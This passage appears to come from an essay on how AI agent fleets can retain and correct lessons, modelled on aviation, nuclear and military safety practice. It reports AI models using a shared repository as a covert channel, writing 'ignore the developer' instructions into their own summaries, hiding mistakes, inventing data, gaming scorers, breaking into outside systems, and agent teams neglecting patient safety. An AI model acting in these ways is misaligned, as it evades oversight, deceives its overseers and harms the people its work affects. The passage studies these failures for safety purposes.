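Keeping these records barely slows anything down. The software can fill in most of the fields, but someone has to think about the scope.

### Trying a lesson on a few instances first

The FAA could test a lower traffic pattern near Los Angeles because one airport could change its pattern without the others and someone was already counting the collision alarms. A fleet operator can test a new lesson in the same way, by giving it to a small, randomly chosen group of instances and comparing their results with those of the rest.

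Suppose that 10,000 instances each do ten tasks a day and fail 5 percent of the time, and that a wrong lesson doubles the failure rate. (These figures are invented.) If every instance receives the lesson, the fleet has 5,000 extra failures a day. If only 1 percent of instances receive it, there are 50 extra failures, and the trial group has about 100 failures instead of 50. If failures are independent, the usual 50 would typically vary by only about seven by chance, so a day is long enough to catch the mistake.

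A trial also delays good lessons. If a good lesson would cut the failure rate from 5 to 4 percent, holding it back from 99 percent of the fleet for a day causes 990 avoidable failures. Holding back the wrong lesson prevents 4,950 failures, assuming that the operator would otherwise also have needed a day to notice the harm. With these numbers, the trial is worth the delay if more than one lesson in six is wrong. That is the case for lessons that have passed only the single test described above, of which 36 percent are wrong, but not for lessons that have passed two independent tests, of which 3 percent are wrong. An operator who trusts the reviewers less should therefore rely more on trials.

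A one-day trial of this size can't confirm that the good lesson works, because 40 failures instead of 50 could easily be luck. It also can't rule out rare disasters. If a lesson causes one disaster in every 100,000 tasks, a trial of 1,000 tasks has only a 1 percent chance of revealing it, but the whole fleet would have about one a day. NASA's long record of safe landings despite foam strikes couldn't rule out a rare disaster either. For lessons about deleting data or moving money, the operator has to consider what could go wrong as well as how often something has gone wrong.

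Trials are easier to run with AI instances than with people, since instances start with the same weights and a computer can assign them to groups at random. But the trial and comparison groups may be harder to keep separate. If the trial group writes to the same shared memory as everyone else, the lesson can reach the comparison group in a reworded form. Instances can also communicate through channels that nobody intended for that use. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a case in which models in separate training runs used an internal software repository as a message board to exchange requests and answers.

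None of the memory experiments described so far tested staged release. The case for it rests on this arithmetic and on human practice.

### Recalling a lesson and the work that relied on it

An airworthiness directive can require repairs to every aircraft with a faulty part because owners keep records of the parts in their aircraft. An AI fleet needs a similar log of which lessons were in each instance's context during each task. When a lesson turns out to be wrong, the operator can then stop the software from retrieving it and look up every task it may have affected.

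AAIF points out that deleting an entry can leave its information in summaries, user profiles, caches and other memories. To keep agents from repeating the error, a recall of a wrong lesson also has to cover anything a model derived from tasks done under that lesson. Storing a correction may work better than deleting the lesson.

Fried and Sabin report that an unreleased OpenAI model wrote instructions into the summaries of its own context, including directions to ignore messages from the developer. OpenAI identified 27 affected summaries. Because a summary replaces the earlier text, an instance that continued from one of them would have had the bad instruction but perhaps not the events behind it. The case suggests that an operator can trace such text, at least inside its own systems, although the count doesn't show how many summaries OpenAI missed.

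Restoring an old copy of the whole store is quicker than tracing every lesson derived from a wrong one, but it throws away every good lesson written since. Neither method repairs finished work. If 2,000 tasks retrieved the wrong lesson and it changed the result of 100 of them, nobody can tell from the log which 100, so somebody has to check or repeat all 2,000. Some results, such as a payment to a stranger, may be impossible to reverse.

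Withdrawing a bad lesson is one of the few safeguards that could work better for agents than for people. Employees told to forget a bad rule will still remember it and may keep using it, but a new agent instance starts without the rule unless something puts it back into its context. This advantage disappears if a developer has trained the lesson into the weights, so developers should keep a lesson in shared memory until it has a good record, even if training would make agents follow it more reliably.

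Logging also adds little delay to new lessons. If recall is quick and complete, an operator can accept the risk of releasing harmless-looking lessons after a lighter review.

### A named owner who has to show that the problem is fixed

The armed forces kept having the same problems when no office was responsible for fixing them. Even when a problem had an owner, they sometimes closed it before anyone had tested the solution. Ownership works when the owner has the authority to make the change and must produce evidence that it worked.

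Agents can also each leave a problem for another to handle, as Srinivasan and colleagues found in the experiments with software teams. In one, a project manager and eight coders wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 patients in the test group had sepsis. Meeting the first goal meant treating at least 27 patients at $4,000 each, and discharging the other 73 at $500 each would bring the average cost to $1,445. The program's design therefore showed which goal the team had put first.

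With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for programs written by a single instance. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, and 5 points or less with two weaker models. In the transcripts, teams less often ran the complete program on real data, and they were less likely to try to fix a danger to patients when they noticed one. Each coder had a module to write and mostly kept to it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. It also happens when bystanders at an emergency each leave it to someone else to help.

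Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, and neither did requiring them to pass concerns to the manager. Making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better, but results were uneven on two of the five models. Only a safety lead combined with a written safety specification from the manager reliably brought the teams back to the level of a single instance.

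The two measures seem to work in different ways. Averaged over the models, a safety lead raised the share of cases caught by 26 points, but only 6 points remained after the researchers adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, found a danger and tried to fix it. The specification alone raised the share by 15 points before this adjustment and 14 after it. Apparently the lead got the team to check the whole system, while the specification made each coder more cautious.

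The combination also did best in a second experiment, in which teams built a news recommender and had to choose between popular articles and accurate ones. Even with it, teams running on one model scored 8 points below the single instance, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap. When teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 wrote consulting proposals, adding only an independent ethics lead raised their ethics scores above a single instance's.

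This is useful evidence for having an owner, but it doesn't show better judgment. A program that treated every patient for sepsis would catch every case, but at great expense. The study also covered only Anthropic's models, and each run lasted only one project.

A recurring fault needs an owner that outlasts any single instance, because an instance ends with its task. The owner should be a person, or at least a permanent role with a list of open problems that each new instance takes over. For example, if a payment tool leaves out the tax and instances have learned to add it by hand, the owner has to get the tool repaired and then retire the workaround. If the workaround remains after the repair, every instance will charge the tax twice. The owner can close the problem when new payments are correct without the workaround.

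Naming an owner causes little delay at first, since instances can use the workaround while the owner works on the repair. Repairs can fall behind if one person owns thousands of minor faults, so the operator should first assign the faults that cause the most workarounds.

### Inspecting whether others have acted

Owners report on their own work, so they may judge it too generously. The nuclear power industry, for example, added outside inspection after a lesson from one plant failed to reach another.

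On September 24, 1977, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost the water supply to a steam generator. Derivan, the shift supervisor, recalls in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the cooling water in the reactor heated up and expanded until a relief valve opened. The valve stuck open, and coolant kept escaping. One instrument showed the water level rising, which suggested that the reactor had too much water when it was actually losing it. The reactor was running at low power, and the operators found the open valve after about 20 minutes, so there was no serious damage.

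Eighteen months later, almost the same sequence began at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, but this one was near full power. The operators cut back the emergency cooling because of the misleading water level and took more than two hours to stop the leak. Part of the core melted. According to NEI's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, a fact sheet from the industry's trade association, the accident caused no injuries or deaths.

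The President's Commission on the accident found that the manufacturer and the regulator had disregarded several warnings that operators needed clear instructions for such an event. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at the manufacturer's plants, but the company had not told its customers. One of its senior engineers asked for better instructions 13 months before the accident, but the request got lost inside the company.

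Sending out a bulletin might not have been enough, either, because the lesson could have been lost at nearly every stage. At Three Mile Island, analysts without a nuclear background screened reports from other plants, and the reports sometimes took months to reach the right person. The training department held one two-hour class a year on what other plants had experienced.

In late 1979 the American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It circulates lessons from serious events and sends teams to check whether each plant has acted on the institute's recommendations. The teams include experienced staff from other plants, who know what to look for. The companies have a reason to tolerate the inspections, because an accident at one plant damages the whole industry.

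Inspection has not solved the problem completely. In 2002, when the institute had existed for more than 20 years, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten deep into the lid of the reactor vessel. Citing a GAO audit, NIRS, which campaigns against nuclear power, says the plant's owner had ignored multiple warning signs and that perhaps two months remained before a possible accident.

Inspection can be much quicker inside one fleet. The operator can put instances in a situation where the lesson matters and see what they do, and can repeat this after every change instead of every couple of years. The test has to measure behavior, because agents often retrieve a lesson without using it. Testing doesn't have to delay a lesson's release, but the test situations take time to write, and they have to vary or agents may learn to pass them without handling the real problem.

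The comparison is weaker between companies. An AI developer can learn that a competitor's agents found a way around a control and do nothing about its own controls. No organization regularly checks whether all AI developers have acted on one another's incidents, as the nuclear institute does for plant operators.

### Reporting to a body that doesn't punish

Pilots report their own mistakes to NASA partly because it can't punish them. AI agents have no license to lose, but training can similarly discourage them from reporting mistakes. If a model scores lower for admitting a mistake than for successfully hiding it, training favors hiding it.

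There are signs that something like this happens. Fried and Sabin report that models being trained as GPT-5.6 Sol tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing historical data. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted by Forlini, thinks earlier training had probably rewarded OpenAI's agents for cheating whenever the scoring program failed to detect it. A developer could collect agents' reports of their own mistakes separately and leave them out of the score. That would resemble the pilots' protection, but developers would need to test whether it makes the reports more honest.

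Most proposals concern reports by people and companies. FAS, a science policy organization, proposed a voluntary hub for AI incidents inspired partly by aviation's system. ARI's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) suggested that NIST, the American standards agency, run such a hub because it doesn't regulate AI companies and already works with many of them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and treats mandatory reporting above a threshold and voluntary reporting as separate design choices. Deciding where to send a report is also a problem, since a flaw in one company's model may exist in others. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) introduced FLARE-AI in July. The system is meant to send one report to everyone who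 needs it, but at its release it delivered reports to only a few organizations.

The largest proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's system as a model and describes confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses. Analysts would look for recurring control failures, warn the affected organizations and publish guidance, possibly including tests that others can run. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that a coalition of more than 120 organizations backs the proposal, and that members would have to disclose certain mishaps and keep detailed records.

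SAFE lacks some of what makes the aviation system work. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, points out that NASA, a public body with no commercial interest, runs the aviation system, whereas the participating organizations would run SAFE and governments would only observe. He argues for keeping reports confidential but making the lessons public by default, because developers outside the membership will otherwise repeat mistakes that members already understand.

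A reader's comment below the article raises a harder problem. Pilots get limited immunity for reporting, and lawmakers are unlikely to offer AI companies the same. Air traffic controllers can also see an aircraft on radar without a pilot's report, while outsiders often learn about an AI incident only when the company tells them. Detection that doesn't depend on reports matters because automatic measurements near Washington had recorded far more close encounters than pilots reported.

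OpenAI's record in 2026 shows the value and limits of voluntary publication. In July the company disclosed that models it was testing had broken into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and reports on six other cases. Any employee can flag a case. According to Fried and Sabin, the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, while complex ones take longer. An employee who thinks the company is wrong to withhold a case can appeal to senior leadership, but not to anyone outside the company.

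By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 incidents, which gives other developers much to learn from. Most had occurred in May or June, and the company did not discover or disclose them until months later, according to Forlini. A deadline that starts when someone flags an incident does not shorten the time it goes unnoticed. OpenAI says it has since extended its monitoring to all its reinforcement learning and evaluations, which should help more than publishing faster.

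OpenAI also had not disclosed an incident in which its agents took over a German programming wiki and made more than 15,000 edits. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company as saying the case was "similar to the ones we'd shared". The Navy lost track of recurring problems in much the same way, by leaving out repeats. Similar incidents are worth reporting because a second one gives reason to doubt that the first fix was enough.

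This case led to calls for compulsory reporting. Fortune (2026) reports that Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, asked whether the case proved the need for it, after a member of Congress complained that OpenAI had refused to say whether it knew of cases like the Hugging Face one. Existing rules might not have covered the wiki incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that a European code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report other serious harm, but does not cover misbehavior that causes no security incident or measurable harm. Reports under the code go to authorities rather than the public.

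Near misses, which aviation's voluntary system collects best, are therefore the main gap. It would be sensible to require companies to report serious incidents and to give them a confidential place to report the rest. Confidentiality alone may not bring in many reports, though. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by an organization that evaluates AI models, includes 24 incidents from public sources and only two that companies shared anonymously. The public material often contained too little information to interpret a case easily.

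Reporting takes staff time and may delay a product if an investigation finds something serious. Reporting within a company needn't delay an urgent fix. Publishing a report needs more care, because a detailed account of how an agent got past a control can help attackers before other companies have fixed the same weakness.

### Keeping some instances on different lessons

The slow learners in March's model are useful only because the organization can tell which of them are right. A fleet operator has an advantage here because, for many tasks, software can measure which agents succeed.

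The simplest way to keep a comparison group after a lesson's trial ends is to withhold the lesson at random from a few percent of the tasks that would normally retrieve it. The operator can then notice if a lesson that used to help begins to do harm.

IBM's guidelines raised DeepSeek-V3.2's completion rate by 9.5 points, so an operator who withheld all of them from 50 tasks in every 1,000 would see about five more failures. That is a modest loss for finding out whether the guidelines still work. Withholding a lesson that prevents deaths or large losses is too risky, so the operator should test such lessons in a simulation instead.

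Withholding lessons produces less variety than March had in mind, because the instances still share their weights and will tend to explain a failure in the same way and try the same alternatives. An operator can add variety by giving groups of instances separate stores and letting each group develop its own methods for a few weeks before comparing the results. Good lessons would take weeks to reach the other groups, so this approach suits difficult problems without a known solution better than routine work.

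Running part of the fleet on a different model should add more variety, since that model was trained differently, but lessons will be harder to share if one model is much weaker than the other. Different models may still make some of the same mistakes, so the operator has to measure how often they fail on the same tasks.
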